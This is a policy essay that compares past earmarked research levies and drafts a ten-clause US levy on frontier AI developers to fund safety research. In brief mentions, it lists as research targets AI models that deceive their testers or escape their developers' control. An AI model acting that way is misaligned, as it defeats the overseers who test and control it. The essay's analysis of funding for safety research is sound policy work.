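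The new taxes improve on the old ones because EPA can spend each year's receipts in the following year without a further appropriation (EPA, 2025). But the taxes made only about $1.2 billion available in fiscal 2024, less than half of the $2.5 billion the government had forecast, according to E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall*.

Congress has also used the taxes to replace ordinary funding. Before they returned, it appropriated roughly $1.2 billion a year for Superfund. For fiscal 2026 it appropriated $282.8 million, while EPA planned to spend $1.60 billion of tax receipts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). Yearly funding therefore rose by about $680 million, or 43 cents for each tax dollar. This comparison ignores inflation and a one-off $3.5 billion in the infrastructure act, and Congress might have cut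 the appropriation anyway. But if the chemical tax expires in 2031, the programme will have much less ordinary funding to rely on than it had before the taxes returned.

### The oilheat lapse

The National Oilheat Research Alliance (NORA) collects a fifth of a cent on each gallon of heating oil. Congress authorised the levy in 2000, and the authority expired on February 6, 2010. By then Senator Jeff Bingaman, who chaired the Senate energy committee, had become concerned about how little of the money went to research. He asked GAO to investigate NORA and a similar body funded by a levy on propane.

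GAO found that NORA had collected about $107 million from 2001 to 2008 and had spent about $68 million on consumer education, including advertising, and only about $6 million on research. GAO also questioned whether Congress had meant the two levies to pay for activities such as attending political conventions. At a hearing that September, published as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *PERC and NORA* (2010), Bingaman complained that Congress was letting a fossil fuel industry tax itself or its customers "in order to lobby and increase its market share".

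Bingaman did not oppose such levies in principle. He had co-sponsored the law that created the propane levy, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *GAO Audit Fuels Chairman's Concerns* (2010). But his objections were a major reason the renewal stalled, according to Fuel Oil News' *OMA Aims to Renew NORA*. NORA's president, John Huber, also blamed the slow pace of legislation. Meanwhile the levy stopped, and the industry postponed or cancelled much of the work it had funded.

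After Bingaman left the Senate, supporters added the renewal to a farm bill that President Obama signed on February 7, 2014. Oil & Energy's *NORA Is Back* (2014) described the new terms. At least 30 percent of the money had to go to research and development, and no more than 30 percent could go to consumer education. Fuel dealers could no longer pass the levy on to residential customers.

The lapse probably left the research better off. At the old share of about 6 percent, NORA's $12 million annual budget would have provided less than $3 million for research over four years. Once collection resumed that April, NORA planned to spend $3 million to $4 million on research every year, according to Fuel Oil News' *NORA is Back in Business* (2014). The increase shows that a deadline can force a reform, though letting a levy lapse is not a good way to manage research.

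The propane levy strengthens this argument because it has no sunset. Its administrators had spent 51 percent of the money on consumer education and 8 percent on research. When Congress renewed the oilheat levy in 2014, it adopted versions of GAO's suggestions for that levy. Congress made only technical changes to the propane law, according to GAO's *Propane and Heating Oil* (2010). The two levies had similar faults and the same critics, so the oilheat levy's deadline is the most likely reason Congress fixed only that one.

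Congress renewed the oilheat levy again in December 2018, extending it until February 2029, as Fuel Oil News' *Trump Signs Farm Bill, Reauthorizing NORA Till 2029* reported. The longer term came with a requirement that NORA put 25 percent of each year's receipts into escrow for ten years. Energy Marketers of America (2023), an industry group, attributes this requirement to how the Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of bills. The figure probably reflects the usual assumption by Congress's forecasters that each dollar from such a levy lowers other tax revenue by about 25 cents, because it reduces the payers' taxable income. Under that assumption, spending every dollar a levy collects would appear to increase the deficit, which makes a long renewal harder to pass.

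### Drug-review fees

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees to review their products. The fees fund reviews rather than open research, but they are the best American example of repeated renewal. Congress has renewed them six times, for five years each. The first renewal came about seven weeks late, in November 1997, and the latest came on September 30, 2022, the last day of the old term.

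Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate performance goals, which the health secretary sends to Congress in a letter. For example, the FDA aims to decide on 90 percent of applications for drugs with new active ingredients within ten months of formally accepting them for review, or six months for priority drugs. The goals are not legally binding, but an agency that misses them has to negotiate with the same companies at the next renewal. The companies want the fees to continue because a lapse could delay their products.

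This arrangement gives the payers a lot of influence over their regulator. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Their study can't prove that the deadlines caused the problems, since drugs approved just before a deadline may differ in other ways. But a safety research fund that negotiated its goals with the companies it studied would face a similar danger, and would have less to offer them in return.

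The law also protects the FDA's ordinary funding with two conditions, known as triggers. Congress must appropriate at least as much for the agency's salaries and expenses, apart from fees, as it did in fiscal 1997, with an adjustment for rising costs. The FDA must also keep spending ordinary money on drug review at its adjusted 1997 level. In simplified form:

ordinary spending on drug review ≥ 1997 spending × adjustment for inflation

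If ordinary funding falls too far below either level, the FDA cannot use the fees. If the required spending were $200 million and the fees raised $1 billion, a legislature that cut ordinary spending to $150 million would save $50 million and lose $1 billion. This fits Patashnik's advice well, because keeping the promise costs less than breaking it.

The triggers have two weaknesses. They preserve ordinary spending only at its 1997 level, so fees have paid for most of the growth since then and now cover most of the cost of drug review. The executive can also break the spending condition without a vote in Congress. When the health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025, some observers warned that ordinary spending might fall below the required level and that the agency might then lose its fees.

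The current term ends on September 30, 2027. The FDA opened the renewal process with a public meeting in July 2025 and then began talks with the industry. The health secretary must send recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, which leaves Congress less than nine months to enact them.

### The firearms excise

The Pittman-Robertson Act of 1937 reserved a federal tax on guns and ammunition for wildlife work, including research. Manufacturers and importers pay 10 percent on handguns and 11 percent on other firearms and ammunition. The tax has no sunset, so its supporters have never needed a renewal. Congress at first appropriated less than the tax raised, but the money has had a permanent appropriation since 1951. In some recent years it has exceeded $1 billion.

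Gun makers supported the earmark from the beginning because they were already paying a tax on their products, and more wildlife meant more hunters as customers. Hunting groups and state wildlife agencies also defend the tax. In 2022 Andrew Clyde, a Georgia congressman, introduced a bill to repeal it and attracted more than fifty co-sponsors. Hunting and conservation groups objected, several co-sponsors withdrew, and the bill never reached a vote.

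That support may weaken as more people buy guns for reasons other than hunting. In 2019 Congress made it easier for states to spend the money on shooting ranges and on recruiting hunters. Both changes give the payers more in return, although money spent on a shooting range can't be spent on wildlife research.

The act also has an unusual protection against diversion. A state can receive money only if it has passed a law reserving hunters' licence fees for its fish and game agency. If the state takes $5 million of those fees for its general budget, it can lose its whole federal grant, perhaps $20 million, until it puts the money back. The federal government can therefore protect a state earmark that its legislature could otherwise repeal.

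### Yearly renewal in New York

New York charges gas and electric companies for energy research under a law that the legislature has to pass again every year. The money goes to the state's energy research authority. The state's memorandum on the governor's 2026 budget proposal describes the legislation as "annually enacted".

The 2026 version, in an amended budget bill published by the New York State Senate, caps the charge at $28.725 million. Companies with more than $500,000 in yearly revenue from utility operations in the state share the cost in proportion to their 2024 revenue. A company with a tenth of the companies' combined 2024 revenue would owe up to about $2.9 million.

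The charge pays for research, energy planning and Fuel NY, a programme for fuel emergencies, and the bill sets no minimum share for research. The governor's original bill, according to its title, would have added climate-related expenses of the state's environment department. The amended bill left them out, but the proposal could return in any budget.

Yearly renewal also gives the governor's budget director power over the rest of the authority's money. The authority may not commit any of the charge until the director has approved a financial plan covering its funds "from any source". The director can therefore delay the $28.725 million to win changes in a much larger budget.

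The payers get some protection in return, because the authority must refund any money it has not spent or committed to contracts by the end of the fiscal year. Refunds stop the authority from building up a surplus that the legislature could sweep. They also discourage it from holding money back for a better project next year, so a research agency in this position may favor contracts it can sign quickly over better ones that take longer.

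New York's experience suggests that a small charge can last a long time under yearly renewal if the renewal is part of a budget that has to pass. But the legislature can easily change the charge's amount and purpose, so the charge may continue after it stops funding research.

### The British gambling levy

Britain's statutory gambling levy replaced a voluntary system that had worked badly. Gambling companies had to give something towards research, prevention and treatment, but they could choose the amount, and some gave £1. In 2005, Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but they did not use it until April 6, 2025.

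Companies pay the levy on their gross gambling yield, which is roughly the stakes they keep after paying out winnings. Most online operators pay 1.1 percent, casinos and betting shops pay 0.5 percent, and charity lotteries pay 0.1 percent.

The government allocated 20 percent of the money to research, 30 percent to prevention and 50 percent to treatment. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the expected £100 million or so, and the research share is worth about £24 million. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, opened its first competitions for the money in 2025. The new system has quickly replaced the old one, and GambleAware, the charity that had distributed most of the voluntary money, planned to close by the end of March 2026.

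It is too early to judge the research the levy funds. The government plans to hold the first formal review by 2030, but the levy has no sunset clause, so it will continue if ministers and Parliament do nothing. The review gives payers a chance to criticise the levy, but they cannot end it by delaying a decision.

The research share is less secure than the levy. The 2005 act requires the Gambling Commission, the regulator that receives the money, to spend it on gambling harm and related aims with the consent of ministers and the Treasury, but it does not fix research's share at 20 percent. A future government could move money from research to treatment without asking Parliament to change the act, and a shortage of treatment places would give it a popular reason to do so.

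### What the survivors share

The levies that lasted usually gave someone with influence a reason to fear losing them. Drug companies want quick decisions on their products, and every state has a wildlife agency that depends on the gun tax. The companies that paid the Superfund taxes had no such reason, and those taxes lapsed for more than 26 years.

Payer support is neither sufficient nor necessary for renewal. The oilheat industry wanted its levy but still lost it for four years, while Congress brought back the Superfund taxes without payer support. The surcharge on natural gas that funded the Gas Research Institute ended in 2004, after competition had made pipelines and their customers less willing to pay it.

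Congress also tended to use large bills to revive lapsed levies. It brought back the oilheat levy in a farm bill, the Superfund taxes in two spending packages, and the health insurers' research levy, which lapsed in 2019, in a spending act. A drafter might reasonably set a levy's sunset to coincide with legislation that Congress renews regularly. But Congress now passes much of its legislation in large bills, so this pattern may mostly reflect how Congress legislates.

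These cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to support a firm rule. The drug fees and the gun tax also give their payers benefits that open research rarely does. Several of the cases are well known because they lasted. Patashnik reduced this problem in his own work by including two trust funds that supporters proposed but never won, one for energy security and one for removing lead paint.

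The oilheat and propane levies provide the best comparison because they funded similar work in similar industries and GAO examined them together, but one pair can show only that a deadline sometimes produces reform. A proper test would follow every research levy enacted in a given decade, including forgotten ones, from enactment to the present.

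## Drafting a levy on frontier AI developers

New York has already put a levy on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share". The state's Department of Financial Services charges the developers pro rata "to defray the operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs", of administering the act. A developer that pays late can face a penalty equal to the assessment it owes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, treats the penalty as recovery of the unpaid sum, though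 the act's text might also let the state collect both the assessment and the penalty.

The act does not say what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose the oversight office costs $8 million a year and three developers have revenue of $40 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. Equal shares would be about $2.7 million each, while shares based on revenue would be $4 million, $3 million and $1 million. Revenue earned in New York would be the safest measure, because the Maryland Tax Court struck down a tax whose rates depended on worldwide revenue.

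The charge covers only administration because the act is mainly about disclosure. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they don't have to give the state their models for testing, so the state can hardly bill them for tests as a cost of the act. Some narrower research could qualify, because from 2028 the oversight office must publish a yearly report, which can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. A study that helped the office interpret its incident reports would be a fairly ordinary cost of preparing that report, but a five-year programme on how models deceive their testers would not.

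New York is paying for broader research in other ways. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a centre based at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will test advanced models. The centre has $30 million from donors, an initial $25 million from the state university system and further state support, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). It will work with the oversight office when the state asks. If the office hired the centre to analyse a particular incident, the assessment could pay for a little of the centre's research.

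The oversight office opened registration on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). By then, it seems, the state had not published a formula for the shares and no developer had sued over them. The office can write rules "as needed", a broader power than California gives the agency responsible for its similar law. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks both laws could be prime targets for the federal campaign against state AI regulation.

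### What the 2026 proposals would tax and fund

Most of the AI taxes that American politicians proposed in 2026 would help people who lose their jobs or give the public a share of AI's profits. None of the plans described here reserves money for safety research.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax companies in shares rather than money. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of the total, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. The bill also taxes any shares the companies issue later. It covers many more companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described it as a one-time tax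 on those three.

A trust fund would hold the shares. Congress could appropriate 5 percent of the shares' value each year for direct payments to the public and for needs such as health care and housing. The bill could still affect safety, because a seven-member commission would vote the shares with public safety as one of its goals. The bill would let the president dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance", but that limit is probably unconstitutional under Trump v. Slaughter, which let the president dismiss FTC commissioners at will.

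The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, a House bill from Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee, would tax either the value of tokens at 2 percent or AI revenue at 3 percent, whichever raised more. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and would rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on the energy that data centres use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax and would spend some of the revenue on displaced workers.

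Anthropic published its own proposals in June, with separate responses to unemployment of 5 percent, 10 percent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys*. The company also promised $200 million for research, but the fund is voluntary and covers AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic also called for compulsory safety testing of AI models, apparently without proposing a levy to pay for it.

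Ramzanali groups his 34 options by what they tax, such as data centres, chips, data or automation. One would extend the universal service levy to the data centre industry. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. A safety levy on profits would therefore raise nothing from them at present, which is another reason to base the levy on revenue.

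### Who supports taxing AI

Most respondents in two polls supported AI-related taxes, but the questions were not about research. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey in which 64 percent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June survey for Working Families Power, a progressive group, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI, to fund support for workers. Someone who wants help for laid-off workers may not care much about experiments on AI models, so these polls are weak evidence of support for a safety levy.

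AI executives have been more open to taxation in general than to any particular bill. Amodei called a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use a "reasonable solution to the problem", though it was against his economic interest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Sanders that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered when Osmonbekov asked whether it supported the proposed taxes.

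Republicans disagree about taxing AI companies. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that a tax would slow American AI development and push it abroad, while Senator Josh Hawley called the effort to tax them "not bad". Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group, said the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized". If he is right, the case for the job taxes is weaker. The case for a safety levy doesn't depend on unemployment, but for that reason its sponsors may have trouble drawing on the popularity of the job taxes.

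### Paying developers to do the research

A tax credit avoids most of the legal problems of a levy because nobody has to pay anything. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent credit for safety and security research for companies that spend more on it than in the previous year. They would have to publish their findings, with some redactions, and a policy for managing the risks of their models. The credit would end after ten years.

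Suppose a developer spent $100 million last year and $140 million this year. The credit would be worth $10 million if it applies only to the increase, or $35 million if it applies to all of this year's spending. The memo is unclear about which it means. Either way, the developer would have to spend more than $140 million next year to get another credit. That rule reduces the chance of paying for research that would have happened anyway, but a fast-growing company's research budget may rise every year without a credit.

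The credit would also have to be refundable, meaning paid in cash to companies that owe no tax, or unprofitable developers could not use it right away. Developers would still choose what to study. The memo lists eight qualifying areas, including data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, so a company could claim the credit without studying the most dangerous failures. Voluntary research can also end quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself cites OpenAI, which promised 20 percent of its computing power to a new safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later.

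### A draft in ten clauses

This draft is for Congress, and its figures are invented. Three developers earn $40 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion a year from AI, and Congress wants $400 million a year for open safety research.

> 1. Congress imposes a tax on frontier developers, and the IRS collects it.

Drafting the levy as a tax avoids the rule in National Cable Television (1974), which stopped an agency from charging an industry for benefits to the public. The Anti-Injunction Act would then also require developers to pay the levy before suing over it. Sponsors who can't get the votes for a "tax" could copy the health insurers' levy, which Congress called a fee but told courts to treat as a tax. The bill should start in the House, although United States v. Munoz-Flores (1990) upheld an earmarked charge that may have started in the Senate.

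> 2. A frontier developer is any company that trains general-purpose AI models and earned more than $1 billion from them in the previous year.

The draft has no computing threshold because a leading developer could fall below one by training more efficiently. The Sanders bill addresses this by having the Treasury adjust its threshold every year, which gives officials some say over who pays.

This clause is probably the draft's weakest point in court. In Minneapolis Star (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few newspapers, one of which paid about two-thirds of it. Under this draft, the largest developer would pay half the levy. The government would rely on TikTok v. Garland (2025), which upheld a law that singled out one platform because of a danger specific to it. The draft at least avoids exemptions based on what a model writes. Exemptions based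 on content led the Court to strike down the magazine tax in Arkansas Writers' Project (1987). Lowering the revenue threshold would help the defence by spreading the levy across more developers, but it would also make smaller companies pay.

> 3. The levy base is revenue from AI models, including a fair price for models that a developer uses in its other products. It excludes export revenue that the Constitution protects from tax.

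United States Shoe (1998) exempted exports from the harbour tax, but it is unclear how far that exemption extends to online services. If a quarter of the $80 billion fell outside the base, the rate would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67 percent and the levy would still raise $400 million.

The fair-price rule would cover models such as those in Google's free search engine, but developers and the IRS would argue about the price. The House bill counts some transactions between affiliated companies, which leads to similar arguments. Sanders would make each company split off its AI business within 90 days, so that all of the new company's revenue came from AI. That is far too drastic for a levy of half a percent.

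> 4. The levy raises $400 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The IRS sets the rate by dividing that sum by the total levy base, and the rate may not exceed 1 percent.

With all three developers in the base:

rate = $400 million ÷ $80 billion = 0.5 percent

The three developers owe $200 million, $150 million and $50 million. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a levy whose statute specified no amount, so a levy of a fixed sum should easily survive a similar challenge. The 1 percent ceiling is meant to satisfy the three dissenting justices, who wanted the statute to set a rate or a cap.

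If the smallest developer leaves the base, the rate rises to about 0.57 percent and the others pay about $229 million and $171 million. If a court exempts the largest instead, the rate doubles to 1 percent and the other two owe $300 million and $100 million. Because the rate has a ceiling, any further loss of revenue would come out of the research budget, but without one the rate could climb like that of the universal service levy, which has passed 40 percent.

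The draft lets developers list the charge on their bills, because the Fourth Circuit struck down Maryland's ban on doing so. If Congress passed the House bill, its 3 percent tax would raise $2.4 billion from the same three companies, and a sixth of that would cover the whole safety programme.

> 5. The money pays for research on whether AI models could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, could carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without human supervision, or could escape their developers' control. The agency may add other hazards that could cause as much harm.

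The hazards come from the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which is limited to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That definition gives a court a standard to apply, which the words "adequate safety research" would not. It also leaves out subjects such as bias and job losses, so the levy may lose supporters who care more about those.

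> 6. A cabinet secretary appoints an expert board and may dismiss its members. The board's grants take effect after 30 days unless the secretary publishes a reason for refusing them. Nobody who works for a developer may vote on a grant.

In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large companies make rules for their rivals. In Kennedy v. Braidwood (2025), it upheld an expert panel that a secretary could overrule. The clause follows the Braidwood arrangement. It also creates the board by statute, because the Fifth Circuit held in 2026 that the FCC had no authority to create the company that runs the universal service fund.

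The 30-day rule is a response to AHRQ, which issued no new grants for more than a year. Under the draft, a secretary could not stop the research by doing nothing. A secretary could still refuse every grant or dismiss the whole board, and a court would probably not uphold a clause that prevented this. Congress could also copy the Sanders bill's rule that board members may not work for an AI company in the two years before they join or the five years after they leave. The five-year ban might keep away many of the people best able to judge the proposals.

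> 7. Researchers publish their results without official approval. They may not spend levy money on advertising, lobbying or policy recommendations. The board records the cost of each report.

The first sentence makes the results more likely to be trusted by readers, but it forgoes the government-speech defence that saved the beef advertising levy in Johanns (2005). The spending limits distinguish the levy from the one struck down in United Foods (2001), which mostly paid for mushroom advertising, and from the compulsory union fees for public employees that Janus (2018) ended. If the board also chooses projects without regard to their conclusions, it can rely on Southworth (2000), which upheld a student fee distributed on neutral terms. If a developer still wins a challenge, a court could use the cost records to limit the refund to the developer's share of the disputed report's cost.

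> 8. The Treasury transfers the revenue to a trust fund every quarter. The board may spend it without a yearly vote, the money never expires, and automatic budget cuts do not apply to it.

In CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association (2024), the Supreme Court upheld permanent funding of this kind. The transfer should be automatic, because India's government passed on less than 10 percent of the research cess it collected. Money that never expires is also protected from a pocket rescission, which the administration used against foreign aid in 2025. The exemption from automatic cuts is worth $22.8 million a year at the 5.7 percent rate that applied to the health insurers' levy. A later Congress could still take the money by a simple majority.

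> 9. If Congress spends less than $100 million a year from general taxes on AI safety research, the levy rises by the difference, up to the 1 percent ceiling.

The FDA cannot use its drug-review fees if its ordinary funding falls too low. A similar trigger would backfire in a levy on AI developers, because a hostile Congress could end the research by cutting a small budget, and developers might welcome the cut.

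The draft instead makes developers pay for a cut in general funding. If Congress reduced that funding to $70 million, the levy would rise to $430 million, and the largest developer would owe $215 million instead of $200 million. Developers would then have a reason to lobby against the cut. However, Congress might like moving the cost to developers. Total research funding would stay at $500 million, but supplanting would become easier.

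> 10. The levy has no end date. Congress's auditor reviews it every five years.

If the levy had an expiration date, AI developers would have no more reason to want it renewed than the companies that paid the Superfund taxes, which lapsed for more than 26 years. But the people who run a permanent levy may become complacent, and Congress reformed the oilheat levy only after it had expired. If the bill can't pass without an expiration date, a ten-year term would be reasonable.

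### The open tax and the testing fee

The ten clauses describe an openly enacted tax with a fixed sum. The government would not have to show that developers benefit, and it would keep collecting the money while they sue. But legislators would have to vote on the record for a new tax on some of the richest companies in the country, and if developers won their free-speech case after three years, the government could owe them $1.2 billion in refunds.

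The other version is a regulator's fee that covers only testing and closely related research. Suppose the law required developers to submit each new frontier model for testing, and the regulator charged $4 million a model: $3 million for the test and $1 million for research to develop and check the test methods. If the three developers submitted six, five and four models, the fee would raise $60 million, including $15 million for research.

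| Developer | AI revenue | Tax | Tax as share of revenue | Models tested | Fee | Fee as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | $40 billion | $200 million | 0.5% | 6 | $24 million | 0.06% |
| Middle | $30 billion | $150 million | 0.5% | 5 | $20 million | 0.07% |
| Smallest | $10 billion | $50 million | 0.5% | 4 | $16 million | 0.16% |

The fee is much easier to defend as a payment for a service. The free-speech argument against it is also weaker, because the research is part of a wider regulatory scheme, as the advertising was in Glickman (1997), which upheld the levy on California fruit. In California, a similar state fee would probably need only a simple majority of the legislature, since Proposition 26 exempts charges for the reasonable cost of inspections.

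Most of the research would disappear, however. The regulator could pay for a better test of whether a model helps with weapons, but it would struggle to justify a study of why models deceive people unless the tests depended on it. The regulator would also have to document its costs, and developers could ask a court to block the fee before they paid. The smallest developer would pay a larger share of its revenue than the others. If each developer submitted one fewer model, the research budget would fall from $15 million to $12 million. A regulator that depends on these fees may also become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them, a long-standing worry about drug review.

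The fee also needs legislation. Huamani reported that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. A testing fee could be attached to that process, but the order cannot authorise it. Under Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline (1989), Congress must say so clearly if it wants companies to pay for regulation that doesn't directly benefit them, and Learning Resources v. Trump (2026) held that a power to regulate imports did not include a power to tax them. New York has less left to do, because it could amend the RAISE Act to require tests and to count the cost of developing them as part of administering the act.
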